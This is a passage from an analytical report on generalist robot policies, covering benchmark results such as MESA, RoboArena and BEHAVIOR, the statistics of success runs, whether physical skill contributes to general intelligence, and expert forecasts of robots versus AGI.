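High scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, can mislead because the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. The best models now succeed more than 98% of the time, but *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that scores above 90% come mostly from memorisation. A robot that has always found the bowl on the left can reach to the left without recognising the bowl. *MESA* (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that current robot foundation models trained on the original data almost never succeed on altered versions of the tasks. The coding agent in *OpenRUA* did far better, but it had no LIBERO training to memorise.

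Wilcox and colleagues designed MESA, published in November 2026, to distinguish between different kinds of novelty, because a test on which every model scores near zero is not much more useful than one they all pass. They gave each model about 100 simulated demonstrations per task for 70 single-arm tasks, or about 120 per task for 57 two-arm tasks. Every scene contains several objects the robot could plausibly move, so the robot has to follow the instruction to succeed.

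The best of the seven trained models, π0.5, averaged 52.0% on one-arm tasks and 48.7% on two-arm tasks. The researchers also tried OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on the two-arm tasks. The model had no training on those tasks and controlled the hands by calling software tools.

| Two-arm test | π0.5, fine-tuned | GPT-6.1 Sol, no robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 68.7% | 41.2% |
| Different arm or direction of handover | 70.5% | 41.8% |
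| New examples of familiar objects | 48.1% | 43.9% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| New kinds of object | 18.6% | 52.4% |

The bottom row explains much of what Epoch AI observed about transfer. With new kinds of object, π0.5 often moved its hands well enough but picked the wrong thing. Wilcox and colleagues measured this with

*L* = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

where *S* is how often the robot did the requested task and *D* is how often it did another possible task in the scene instead. *L* was 92.9% on familiar tasks and 28.7% with new kinds of object. In other words, when π0.5 completed something with an unfamiliar kind of object, it was the wrong job about seven times in ten.

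GPT-6.1 Sol had the opposite problem. It recognised new objects as easily as familiar ones but succeeded at only 13.1% of familiar tasks with moving parts, such as doors and drawers. Its figures are less precise because it had 10 trials per task instead of 50.

Wilcox and colleagues added demonstrations of 736 other tasks to the fine-tuning data, which used the same actions with different objects, and found no consistent improvement. Better training before fine-tuning helped more. π0.5 with 10 demonstrations per task consistently beat the older π0 with 100.

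#### RoboArena

Friction and cloth behave differently in simulation, so simulated results need checking on real robots. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) organised real-robot tests at seven academic institutions that all had the robot arm used for the DROID recordings. Evaluators at each institution choose their own tasks rather than repeating a fixed list. They run two policies on the same task without knowing which is which, and record which did better. The first study covered seven policies and more than 600 trials.

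The results become Elo scores, as in chess. In the figures that Wilcox and colleagues published in November 2026, π0.5 has 1,594 points and π0 has 1,449. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 145 points means that π0.5 should win about 70% of their comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−145/400)) ≈ 0.70

An Elo score does not measure how often a robot completes a task, since a policy can win a comparison by dropping the cup closer to the shelf. But blind comparisons on tasks the developers did not choose are hard to game. They also rank the models in broadly the same order as MESA, which makes MESA's simulated results more credible.

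#### The BEHAVIOR Challenge

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by Stanford, tests much longer jobs. In 2026 it consisted of 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, in seven simulated scenes. A robot with wheels and two arms had 1.5 times the average human time to complete each task. Its score was the fraction of the task's goal conditions it met. For example, if the task was to put four plates in a cupboard, a robot that put away three might score 0.75.

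Results improved a great deal between the 2025 and 2026 contests. The 2025 winner, Robot Learning Collective, scored 0.260 and fully completed 12.4% of its attempts at 50 tasks. In 2026 the second-placed team scored 0.615 and completed 41.2%, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026). Part of the difference could come from the 50 tasks added in 2026. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the 50 tasks both contests shared, the 2025 winners raised their score from 0.260 to 0.371, even with a shorter time limit. They came ninth in 2026, so the leading teams presumably improved by more.

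These scores are for robots with plenty of task-specific training. The organisers provided 200 human demonstrations of every task, 1,950 hours in all, yet the second-placed robot still left most jobs unfinished. Testing on public examples can also overstate a system's ability. The fourth-placed team completed 45.4% of its attempts on the public set but only 32.0% in the organisers' private test. On a real robot, the team's underlying control model averaged 57.92% on 12 tabletop tasks, compared with 26.67% for π0.5.

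Larchenko and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to control the robot in 14 tasks that were hard for their learned policy. Astra scored 0.639 on these tasks, compared with 0.108 for the policy. It had first practised each task in the simulator, where it could study human demonstrations, restart from a saved moment and check which goals it had met. It wrote down what worked, and a fresh copy of the model began the test with those notes. The researchers did not change the model's parameters. Astra succeeded in 8 of 17 first attempts on layouts it had not practised.

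Astra's practice is also task-specific preparation, but the AI does most of it. It is also slow and expensive. A typical attempt took about 38 minutes, roughly 17 times as long as the simulated time that passed, and cost tens of dollars. The simulation paused while Astra was thinking, but a pot on a real stove would keep heating.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) compares Astra with 40 publicly listed robot policies on RoboDojo, another set of simulated tasks. Astra had the highest average success rate at 22.48%, compared with 19.34% for the runner-up, the best of the 40, and 0.88% for the older GPT-5.5. On precision tasks, however, Astra succeeded only 4% of the time, while the runner-up succeeded 16.75% of the time.

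### Why a good demonstration proves little

Suppose a robot succeeds at a task half the time. If its developers film five attempts, the chance of recording at least one success is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The video of that success is genuine, but it would look the same if the robot almost always succeeded.

An unbroken run of successes is better evidence, but it has to be long. A robot that fails 1% of the time will get through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ. To support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

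0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The developers therefore need about 300 trials without a single failure. If one trial fails, they need about 470 in total. The same calculation shows how much a shorter run can support, with Generalist's published runs for GEN-1 as examples:

| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate that fits, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 86 (folding T-shirts) | 3.4% |
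| 200 (folding boxes) | 1.5% |
| 1,800 (packing blocks) | 0.17% |

The block-packing run is impressive by this standard, but the T-shirt run is too short to establish a 99% success rate by itself. The calculation also assumes that nobody picked the best of several runs and that later trials resemble those in the test. Eighteen hundred successes with the same blocks on the same table are weak evidence of how a robot would handle a wet glass.

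Small tests can also make a robot look worse than it is. *HandsOn* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for robot hands with fingers, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 ten trials at each of 66 tasks. GPT-6 succeeded in 29 of the 660 trials, or 4.4%. It failed all ten trials on many tasks, but by the calculation above, its true success rate on any one of them could be as high as 26%. The overall success rate is much more reliable than the rates for individual tasks. Likewise, the 1,000-task study has enough trials to support an average of 78%, but its two trials per task provide almost no evidence about whether the robot can reliably open a particular bottle.

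Kowshik and colleagues ran only 15 trials of each real task. After practice, their robot succeeded in 12 of 15 trials with the knife and the donut, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

### Present robots on the five grades

Most industrial robots today are still at grade 1, with a program for each job. At grade 2, an engineer combines ready-made skills, though coding agents can now do much of the combining. The most reliable learned systems are at grade 3, which requires fine-tuning on data for the task. These include GEN-1, the BEHAVIOR entries that learned from demonstrations, and the robots that fold laundry and pack orders for paying customers.

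GEN-1.5 and the 1,000-task robot have reached grade 4 for short actions, since both can start from one demonstration, though they fail between a fifth and two fifths of the time. Kowshik and colleagues' robot also starts from one demonstration, but it then needs hours of practice and someone to set up the training.

At grade 5, where the robot gets no example, the results depend heavily on what counts as new. π0.7 succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks that its developers selected, whereas DreamZero fully completed 22.5% of its unseen tasks with the Franka arm. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 42.8% on the two-arm tasks in MESA, and π0.5 scored zero on the ten long tasks before it received a demonstration. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that a model can control unfamiliar two-armed robots on tasks nobody has shown it. If blind tests like RoboArena's support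 the claim, the model would be the clearest case of grade 5 so far.

The definition of a generalist robot sets no minimum success rate, so π0.7 and GEN-1.5 already qualify. A customer would probably want a higher success rate. Getting a robot to succeed 99 times in 100 still requires recording about an hour of data for each task, and so far that has been enough only for simple tasks.

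## Whether physical skill leads towards general intelligence

The contribution claim is that building generalist robots helps to produce AGI. Moravec and Brooks argued for it from the history of evolution. Other arguments, which don't depend on how animals evolved, are that words need a link to perception and action, that intelligence requires predicting the physical world, and that a mind has to learn from the consequences of its actions.

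Robots could contribute to general AI directly, if robot data or physical skill made a model better at reasoning, or indirectly, if they brought in money, research methods or hardware that helped people build it. All three arguments are for a direct contribution. Researchers can now test for one, because many robot models are general models with extra training.

### Whether words need perception and action

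Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, because each definition leads only to more unfamiliar words. Harnad (1990) used this example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* to argue that a computer which only manipulates symbols has the same difficulty, so its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

Harnad's solution was to ground a basic set of words in the senses. A neural network would learn to sort sensory data into categories, such as horses and striped things, and connect each category to a name. The system could then learn "zebra" from the description "a striped horse". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network of words linked to their definitions. Because the definitions are circular, some words must get their meaning from outside the dictionary, but the rest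 can be learned from definitions alone. So even if Harnad is right, a system may need direct experience for only part of its vocabulary.

The philosopher John Searle argued that a robot body would not give a computer understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Critics suggested that the whole system might understand Chinese if it had cameras and microphones. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) recounts Searle's reply that these would supply "just more Chinese", since their signals would also reach the person as symbols. If Searle is right, a robot is no closer to understanding than a chatbot, so his argument gives no reason to pursue understanding by building robots.

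Another reply doesn't depend on what understanding is. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad's problem concerns only symbolic AI, in which programs apply rules to symbols. Language models are neural networks that learn from how people use words, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that meanings may be grounded in other symbols. Models trained on pictures as well as text also connect the word "cup" to photographs of cups, which gives them much of the link to perception that Harnad wanted without a robot handling one.

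These models can also reason, which is hard to explain if words mean nothing to a model without a body. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots without any fine-tuning for the test. Its results on individual tasks show what it could and couldn't do:

| RoboDojo task | GPT-6 Astra | Best of 40 robot policies |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange the largest number | 60.0% | 4.7% |
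| Solve an equation | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| Build a tower | 2.0% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0.0% | 59.3% |

Astra did much better than the robot policies when the hard part was working out what to do, but much worse when the hard part was the movement. Its failures are consistent with a weaker version of Harnad's argument, that a model needs physical experience to learn about things like contact and force. Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*. Astra succeeded at only 11.1% of simulated tasks that required precise alignment and combined turning and moving. On real robots its overall success rate was 40%, though it was reliable at basic picking and placing.

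But a person can know where a tube goes and still lack the steady hand to put it there. Astra's failures show that it lacks physical skill. They are less clear evidence of how much physical understanding it lacks, since its view of the scene or the interface it used to move the arms could also have caused them.

### Whether intelligence requires predicting the physical world

The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that AI should learn how the world works, and how to act in it, largely by watching. A model that can predict that pushing a glass towards the edge of a table could break it can reject that plan before acting. On this view, predicting the physical world is a basic part of intelligence, and a model trained mainly on text will never be able to do it.

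*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a video model that LeCun and colleagues at Meta used to test the idea. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video with some patches hidden. The model had to predict a numerical summary of each hidden patch instead of its exact pixels, so it could learn the path of a moving ball without predicting the position of every blade of grass.

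The researchers then froze the video model and trained a smaller network to predict how a robot's movements would change the scene. This took less than 62 hours of the DROID recordings. To plan, the system searches for the movements *a* that make this difference as small as possible:

‖ P(*a*; *s*, *z*) − *z*_goal ‖

Here *z* is the summary of the current camera picture, *s* is the position of the robot's hand, P predicts the summary after the movements, and *z*_goal is the summary of a picture of the finished job. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

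In two laboratories absent from its training data, the system picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 16 of 20 trials. Octo, an older robot model trained by imitation, succeeded in 3. With a box, the new system completed the full job in 13 of 20 trials but managed only 5 when the task was just to grasp it. The full job includes a grasp, so this result is odd, and it suggests that the extra pictures of intermediate steps helped a great deal. A person had to supply those pictures and try several camera positions to find one that worked. Planning each movement took 16 seconds.

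Assran and colleagues' results support LeCun's view that prediction is useful, but they are poor evidence that a system needs robots to learn to predict. Their system trained on about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data. Its video model also performed well on questions about videos when the researchers connected it to a language model, without using any robot data. The system needed robot data to learn which command causes which movement, so that it could control an arm.

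*What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026) found that, with a fixed amount of training, robot policies did better when at least half of the examples taught them to predict future images or a compressed description of the coming motion, instead of the movement itself. This experiment also shows prediction helping robots, but it gives no evidence that robots improve prediction in general.

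The claim that intelligence requires this kind of prediction is harder to defend now than when LeCun first made it. Models trained largely to predict text can solve equations and write working programs. They might still lack something that only video or physical experience can teach, but reasoning as such can't require it.

### Learning from consequences

In *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)*, Stefik (2024) argued that the mainstream models of the time learned from passive data, whereas a useful robot has to experiment and learn from the results. One example is feeding a strawberry to a person who can't use their arms. The robot has to judge how hard to push the fork, what to do if the strawberry breaks or rolls away, and whether the person is ready or about to cough. Children start learning such judgements by handling toys, and Stefik pointed out that even surgeons build on skills from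 childhood.

The description of robots in 2024 is out of date, but few people write down how a strawberry feels on a fork even now. However, an AI can observe the consequences of its actions without a body. A coding agent does this every time it runs a program, which it can do thousands of times in the hours a robot would need to spear a few hundred strawberries, with no cleanup. If learning from consequences produces general intelligence, an AI can do that learning faster and with less human labor in software.

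*An Unexpected Robot Policy* describes selected trials in which Astra also corrected its movements after seeing what had gone wrong. Its parameters stayed fixed and it kept no memory between trials, so it learned nothing lasting, but it could use physical feedback without training on the task.

Robots also struggle to retain what they learn. Training a neural network on a new task can erase what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when developers fine-tune a model on recordings of one real task after another. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) describes vision-language-action models as natural continual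 learners when they train by reinforcement learning. This may be because the model then learns from its own attempts, which are closer to what it already does than a person's recordings are.

A good solution to forgetting could be valuable far beyond robotics, because a chatbot that learns a new job also needs to remember its old ones. Robotics would then contribute indirectly, since general models would use the method and not the robot's skill. A robotics laboratory may well find such a method, but language model researchers have the same problem and the same reason to solve it.

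### What robots gain from general models

The experiments so far show a large benefit in one direction, from general training to robot performance. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected the same small control network to each of nine vision-language models and trained them all on the same robot data. They also trained three of the designs starting from random parameters instead of those learned from the web.

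| Model | Calvin: tasks completed in a row, out of 5 | The same, from scratch | SimplerEnv: success | The same, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma, 3 billion | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

Both tests are simulated. Web training more than doubled every score, although it contained no lessons in how to move an arm.

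It is less certain that a better vision-language model makes a better robot policy. Zhang and colleagues compared nine models' general ability with their results on three robot tests, using the correlation *r*, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on a set of long LIBERO tasks. The best model on SimplerEnv, Kosmos-2, was also the smallest. With only nine models, *r* would have to be above about 0.67 or below about −0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The study therefore found no clear benefit from better models on SimplerEnv or the LIBERO tasks, but it didn't show that better models make worse robots. The researchers also had to estimate the general ability of three of the models from a narrower set of tests.

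Vision may be part of the problem. When the researchers froze the part of each network that processes images during robot training, Calvin scores fell by 1.0 to 3.0 tasks. In a separate experiment, they trained that part of one model to predict real robot movements before freezing it, and the model's SimplerEnv success rate rose from 27.6% to 45.7%. A network needs to recognise a mug to answer questions about it, but to grasp the mug it also needs to know exactly where the rim is.

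In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit with a much larger model. They connected control networks of the same design to vision-language models ranging from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. They froze the vision-language models and trained only the control networks, using the same demonstrations each time.

| Simulated test | Models of 2–32 billion parameters | Model of 552 billion |
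|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, altered objects and surroundings | 22.8–31.3% | 45.1% |
| RoboCasa, unfamiliar kitchens | 42.8–45.6% | 54.9% |
| DexJoCo, two robot hands, everything varied | 20.7–22.1% | 24.4% |

On one set of LIBERO tasks, the largest model did better with 10 demonstrations per task (87.8%) than a 2-billion-parameter model did with 50 (85.6%). It also plugged in a real phone charger in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 4 of 10 for the small model.

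Size alone may not explain these gains. Scores on LIBERO-PRO did not rise steadily with size, and one model with 32 billion parameters did worse than its 2-billion-parameter relative. The largest model also came from a different developer and received more than twice as many pieces of image and text for each decision in the RoboCasa timing test. Training on robot data also substituted well for size. π0.5, a far smaller model trained on a lot of robot data, plugged in the charger in 8 of 10 trials, which is too close to 9 of 10 to show a difference.

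The results of *VLM4VLA* and *ScaleVLA* are compatible, because moderate differences between small models may matter little for robots, while a much stronger model helps, especially when the scene has changed or demonstrations are scarce. The large improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo fits this pattern.

Training models to reason about the physical world has had mixed effects on robot control. Zhang and colleagues trained vision-language models on questions about distances, pointing and robot scenes before giving them robot data. One set of questions raised a model's score on similar questions by 60%, but its Calvin score fell slightly, from 3.86 to 3.76. None of the seven versions they tried beat the original model. *RoboAlign* (2026) also found that models specialised in this kind of reasoning often fail to improve robot control or make it worse. However, *MultihopSpatial*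 (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on multi-step spatial questions, and the model improved on five other spatial tests and also made a better robot policy.

The training in *MultihopSpatial* consisted of questions about pictures, so its gains are evidence that a model can get better at spatial reasoning without controlling a robot.

General models can also be combined with robot policies. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a team at the robotics company Galbot used Astra to correct the targets of the robot policy π0.5, and the combination succeeded at 48% of a selection of RoboDojo tasks. Astra was much less useful for walking. It failed all five attempts at an obstacle course, and 30 seconds of movement took almost three hours because it required 250 calls to the model at about 40 seconds each.

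### What robot training does to general models

In most experiments, vision-language models get much worse at answering questions after training on movement, the opposite of what we would expect if physical skill improved reasoning. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that after training only on robot data, Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a test that asks whether certain objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing the robot data with an equal amount of ordinary questions about pictures did not prevent the loss.

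A score near zero probably means the model had stopped giving usable answers, because POPE questions have yes-or-no answers and random guessing would get about half of them right. The score therefore doesn't measure how much the model could still recognize in the pictures. But a model that can't give usable answers is no better at reasoning in any useful sense.

*Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's PaliGemma with two robot models that Physical Intelligence made from it. It also tests a way to undo the damage from robot training by combining a robot model with the original.

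| Model | General questions about pictures | Spatial questions about robot scenes | Robot success on LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 21.7% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 0% | 90.0% |
| PaliGemma and π0.5 combined | 48.7% | 17.3% | 88.1% |

The robot models did badly even on questions about robot scenes, where one might expect practice to help. To combine two models, the researchers subtracted PaliGemma's parameters from the robot model's, split the difference into many separate changes and chose how much of each to keep:

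combined parameters = PaliGemma's parameters + Σ *α*ₖ × change *k*

Each *α*ₖ lies between 0 (discard the change) and 1 (keep all of it). A simple average of PaliGemma and π0-FAST could not control the robot at all, so it matters which changes are kept.

The combined model shows that one network can hold both abilities. But it did not beat PaliGemma on any of the language or reasoning tests, so the robot skill brought no measurable improvement on them. This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that physical skill leads towards general intelligence, because the method was unlikely to produce a better reasoner than PaliGemma. It uses PaliGemma's own descriptions of pictures as its standard for good language and penalises departures from that standard.

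*LangForce* (2026) offers one explanation for why networks forget language when trained to control robots. It describes a policy that succeeded at 47.8% of simulated kitchen tasks with instructions, and a version trained without instructions that succeeded at 44.6%. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the policy could usually infer the task from the image alone. Training on such data does little to preserve a network's knowledge of language.

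An earlier Physical Intelligence paper, *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025), traced part of the problem to the way developers add a new network for movement to a trained vision-language model. The new network starts with random parameters, so its early errors are large. In the usual design, training responds to these errors by adjusting the vision-language part as well, which disrupts what it learned from the web. One robot, told to put a spoon in a bin, picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

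In knowledge insulation, the movement network can read the vision-language part but can't change it. The vision-language part still has to learn about robots, so it practises predicting movements in a coarser form, as a series of symbols, while continuing to train on pictures and text. In simplified form, training reduces

error in predicting words and movement symbols + error in predicting exact movements

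and the second error adjusts only the movement network. Freezing the vision-language part completely would be simpler, but that version scored 0% at folding shirts. Yu and colleagues later got good results with frozen models on other tasks, using a large movement network, so freezing doesn't always fail.

Insulation made training faster and robots better at following instructions. On a table-clearing task, the older π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level. Web data helped most when the robot had to move objects that were not in its robot training data. On real tasks with the DROID robot, the new method scored 0.55 and π0 0.49, but each figure has a margin of error of 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. Driess and colleagues measured how well robots performed tasks and followed instructions, but did not test whether the model had become better at reasoning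 outside robot tasks. The method also assumes that general knowledge needs protecting from robot training.

The most favourable evidence that physical skill contributes directly to general intelligence comes from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026). The model was trained on robot movements together with pictures and text. It scored only slightly below the original vision-language model on most general tests, and it improved on ERQA, Google DeepMind's test of reasoning about physical scenes. π0, which had no such mixed training, scored 0% on ERQA.

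Xiaomi's researchers suspect that the improvement came from questions and descriptions made from robot recordings, which gave the model practice with a robot's view of the world. If so, the robot data improved a form of reasoning through pictures and words rather than movement. Video from a camera worn by a person in a kitchen might provide much of the same benefit.

### Separating direct from indirect contribution

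The evidence gives little support to the idea that learning physical skills directly improves general intelligence. General models make robots better, but training a general model on movement usually makes it worse unless developers take steps to prevent this. The gain on ERQA is a possible exception, but it concerns scenes similar to those in the robot's own data and is unlikely to extend to unrelated subjects such as algebra. Most of these studies used models with only a few billion parameters, so a larger model might learn more from movement and lose less of its general ability.

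An indirect contribution from robotics to general intelligence is more plausible but has been small so far. iRobot had sold more than 40 million Roombas by 2021, according to Stefik, yet the language models that followed did not grow out of that business. Methods have mostly moved from general AI to robotics. For example, Driess and colleagues borrowed from image and speech models the idea of using separate networks for different kinds of data. Hardware has moved in the same direction, and the largest model in *ScaleVLA* runs on four Nvidia data-centre processors. A large market for household robots could change this by funding cheaper chips and research on continual learning.

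A controlled experiment could settle much of the question. A developer would train three copies of a general model on the same text and pictures, with the same amount of computing. The first copy would also get robot recordings with the movement commands, the second would get the same recordings without the commands, and the third would get an equal amount of ordinary video of people working. The developer would then test all three on problems that don't involve controlling a robot, such as predicting whether a stack of boxes will fall, planning a journey and solving equations.

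If the copy trained on robot recordings with commands does best, it has learned something from acting that it could not learn from watching. If both copies trained on robot recordings beat the one trained on ordinary video, the benefit comes from the footage, which cameras could collect without robots. Equal scores would be evidence against physical skill contributing directly to general intelligence, at least in models of that size. The developer should repeat the test with larger models, because a small network may lose one ability as it gains another.

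An indirect contribution from robotics needs a different test. Researchers could take a training method first developed for robots, such as one that keeps a model from forgetting what it learned earlier, and use it on a model trained without robot data. If that model learns or reasons better than one trained in the usual way, robotics has contributed a useful method, whether or not physical skill has anything to do with intelligence.

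## Which comes first, and what difference the order makes

The precedence claim, that generalist robots can exist before AGI, doesn't depend on whether physical skill improves reasoning. AGI here again means cognitive ability alone. In a loose sense the claim is already true, since π0.7 and GEN-1.5 each do many physical tasks with one model and no AI system yet matches people across all cognitive work. But both models fail too often to run a household robot without supervision, and it is harder to say whether reliable generalist robots will come before AGI.

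### Robots first, reasoning first or both together

In August 2026, Brian Karas, a member of the Security Industry Association's AI advisory board, argued in *RGI on the Path to AGI* that "robotic general intelligence" may precede AGI and that general intelligence will appear "in bodies, not in browsers". Physical work has clear measures of success and customers who pay for it. Robots already in use also produce data that improves later robots, and one robot can share an improvement with every other robot doing the same task.

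Software has much the same advantages. Companies pay for working programs, automatic tests show whether a program works, and coding agents produce records of their attempts that developers can use for training. Success in physical work is also harder to judge than Karas suggests. Checking that a box contains the right items is easy, but two people may disagree about whether a kitchen is clean.

Steve Newman expects the opposite order. In Second Thoughts, he claimed that once AI can do most knowledge work, "highly capable physical robots will follow within a few years at most". A reader asked how plausible the claim was, given that more than a quarter of US GDP comes from industries that rely heavily on physical labour. Newman replied that the methods behind language models were quickly improving robot software, that AI capable of knowledge work could speed up robotics research, and that investment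 would surge once capable robots seemed close. He called all this "handwaving" and was unsure how fast robot hardware was improving. The point about research is the best supported, because language models already write robot programs.

Eric Jang, then head of AI at the humanoid robot maker 1X Technologies, expected in a March 2024 essay that "disembodied AGI and robotic AGI happen at roughly the same time". Jang argued that AI systems which act in the world, for example by ordering a taxi, face the same engineering problems as robots. Both have to store and search large amounts of experience, recognise situations they can't handle, and predict what an action will do before taking it.

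However, two fields can share a problem and solve it at different speeds. In the same essay, Jang explains why software is easier. A programmer can send data from one place to another and trust that it will arrive intact. A robot that tries to flip a light switch may not be able to detect whether the light came on, or even whether the switch moved.

### The position in December 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Michael Rubinstein,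 a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Robots have also improved faster than some experts expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoids, such as buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt, and expected them to take years. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. But *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), Epoch AI's assessment of 14 robot tasks, puts the company's average reliability on these challenges at about 52%. The company had also collected up to nine hours of task-specific data for most of them.

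So far, events fit Newman's order best. AI has done something that no mathematician had managed in more than 160 years, while a robot that unlocks a door may fail on the next attempt. This doesn't settle the order, because AGI requires competence in every kind of cognitive work, and a system that can prove a famous theorem may still do badly at an ordinary office job. Robots could become reliable before AI fills those gaps, in which case Karas or Jang would be right.

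### What forecasters expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks several hundred experts to forecast developments by specific dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported its first results, and Wladawsky-Berger summarised others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a later round, from April and May 2026. On Metaculus, 112 forecasters have answered a question about cheap robots, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*.

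| Milestone | Type | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, or substantially helps | Cognitive | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | Cognitive | 50% by 2030 |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Cognitive | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050 |
| Driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips | Physical | 20% by 2030 |
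| A general-purpose robot that learns tasks from video is on sale for under $20,000 | Physical | 74% before 2030 |

For the AGI forecast, the institute required a commercially available system that "can outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation". It had to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25).

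Robots come first in these forecasts, but the standards for robots and AGI are very different. AGI has to beat nearly all professionals in every non-physical occupation, while the Metaculus question requires a robot "capable of learning new tasks via video", and its headline wording sets no success rate. A cheap humanoid that learned to fold towels but dropped one in three might be enough. A fair comparison would need forecasts of when a robot will do most household chores as well as a good cleaner, and none of these surveys includes that question.

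The cognitive forecasts have also been too cautious. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, so an event that the experts gave a 20% chance of happening by 2030 came in 2026. In the spring survey, the median expert expected the longest software task that AI could do with 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Less than three weeks later, while the survey was still open, Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The experts' date for AGI may well be too late as well.

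Researchers in an older survey got the order wrong. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), led by Katja Grace, surveyed 352 AI researchers, about a fifth of those contacted. They expected machines to take over rote, mechanical tasks first, probably within ten years, and high-level mathematics much later, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task* (2017). Machines learned to do high-level mathematics within those ten years, while robots still struggle with much routine manual work.

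Professional forecasters disagree about manual jobs. On the Metaculus page *Laborers and Movers*, Nathan Metzger calls it nearly inevitable that several companies will sell competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Ľuboš Saloky describes humanoids as still experimental because they are slow and expensive, use a lot of energy, and have immature perception and dexterity. Both could be right, since a warehouse robot doesn't need to be humanoid.

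### Why reasoning AI is ahead

Robots still have far less data to learn from than language models do. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robot software company Skild AI, expects that the first company to deploy many robots will win, because its robots will collect the missing data (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves*). Karas makes the same argument. Getting started is difficult because customers don't want a robot that is bad at its job, but the robot needs data from the job to get better.

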